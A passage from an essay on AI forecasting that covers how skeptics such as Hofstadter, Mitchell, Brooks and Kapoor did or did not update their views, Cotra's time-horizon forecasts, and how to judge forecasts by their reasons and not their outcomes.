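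Many people in the AAAI survey were also both doubtful about AGI and concerned about safety. According to van der Weij, 77% considered designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits a higher priority than pursuing AGI directly.

### Who changed their mind

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), was a longtime skeptic who later changed his mind. He began working on AI in the 1970s and spent decades criticizing the mainstream field, which he thought was avoiding the question of how minds work. In his book he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and Deep Blue proved him wrong in 1997. In June 2022 he was still unimpressed by language models. He and a colleague had asked GPT-3 nonsense questions, such as when Egypt was carried across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and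 it had answered them seriously.

About a year later Hofstadter told an interviewer that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he thought AI would soon eclipse human beings. He had always accepted that machines could match people in principle, but had thought this was too far off to worry about. Even so, he had voiced fear before. Mitchell, his former doctoral student, opens a 2019 book with a meeting at Google where Hofstadter said he was terrified that human creativity might turn out to be easy to mechanize. So his change of mind in 2023 was mostly about timing, and his old fear became urgent, much as Bengio's did in the same months.

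He had held this distrust for more than forty years, but he gave it up within about a year, when he was 78. Mitchell, who is younger and shares much of his training, didn't change her mind. In June 2023, she and LeCun argued in a public debate in Toronto against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark that AI research doesn't pose an existential threat.

Brooks has changed his mind about particular products more than about AI in general. In his January 2026 scorecard, he credits Waymo with keeping its promises about new cities and says that programming assistants have made "real progress". He also calls the present boom the "craziest" he has seen in fifty years and rejects in advance the short timelines that enthusiasts may give for robots. He wrote this ten months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it doesn't show how he would respond to the proof.

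Sayash Kapoor, a skeptic who entered the field long after the winters, reacted similarly to METR's November report. Newsroom America reports that he welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. His reaction is reasonable, since he would have expected the results on judgment, but people of any age find it easier to discuss the half of a report that supports their views.

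Even people who expect rapid progress have had trouble forecasting it. In January, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already felt "much too conservative". METR's November figure was 27 hours. The tasks had changed, so the comparison is loose, but the January forecast now looks more accurate than Cotra thought in March.

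Continued doubt also doesn't prove that somebody is ignoring the evidence. Suppose two researchers see the same two independent results, each ten times as likely if HLMI is near as if it isn't. A researcher who had put the chance that HLMI is near at 1% should now put it at about 50%. One who started at 0.01% should now be at about 1%, and will still sound like a skeptic after raising the estimate a hundredfold. An estimate that doesn't move at all is the sign of a fixed attitude, but outsiders can see this only if skeptics give numbers, and hardly any do.

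### Judging a forecast by its outcome

People who doubted AI's mathematical ability in 2016 may still have reasoned well, because luck can make a sensible forecast fail or a poor one succeed. If somebody gives each of 25 unrelated events a 4% chance, one of them should happen on average, and it would be unfair to call that one forecast a blunder afterwards. Scoring a long list of forecasts avoids this problem only if the items are independent. Brooks's successful predictions about package delivery, care of the elderly and home robots all depend on slow progress with robot bodies, so they count for less than three independent successes would.

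A forecaster's reasons are a better guide, provided they were recorded before the result was known. The case against deep learning in 2018 rested partly on the mistaken expectation that its limits would soon force researchers to try other approaches. Brooks's case against humanoid robots lists faults that anyone can check for, such as batteries that last only minutes and live demonstrations in which a person controls the robot remotely.
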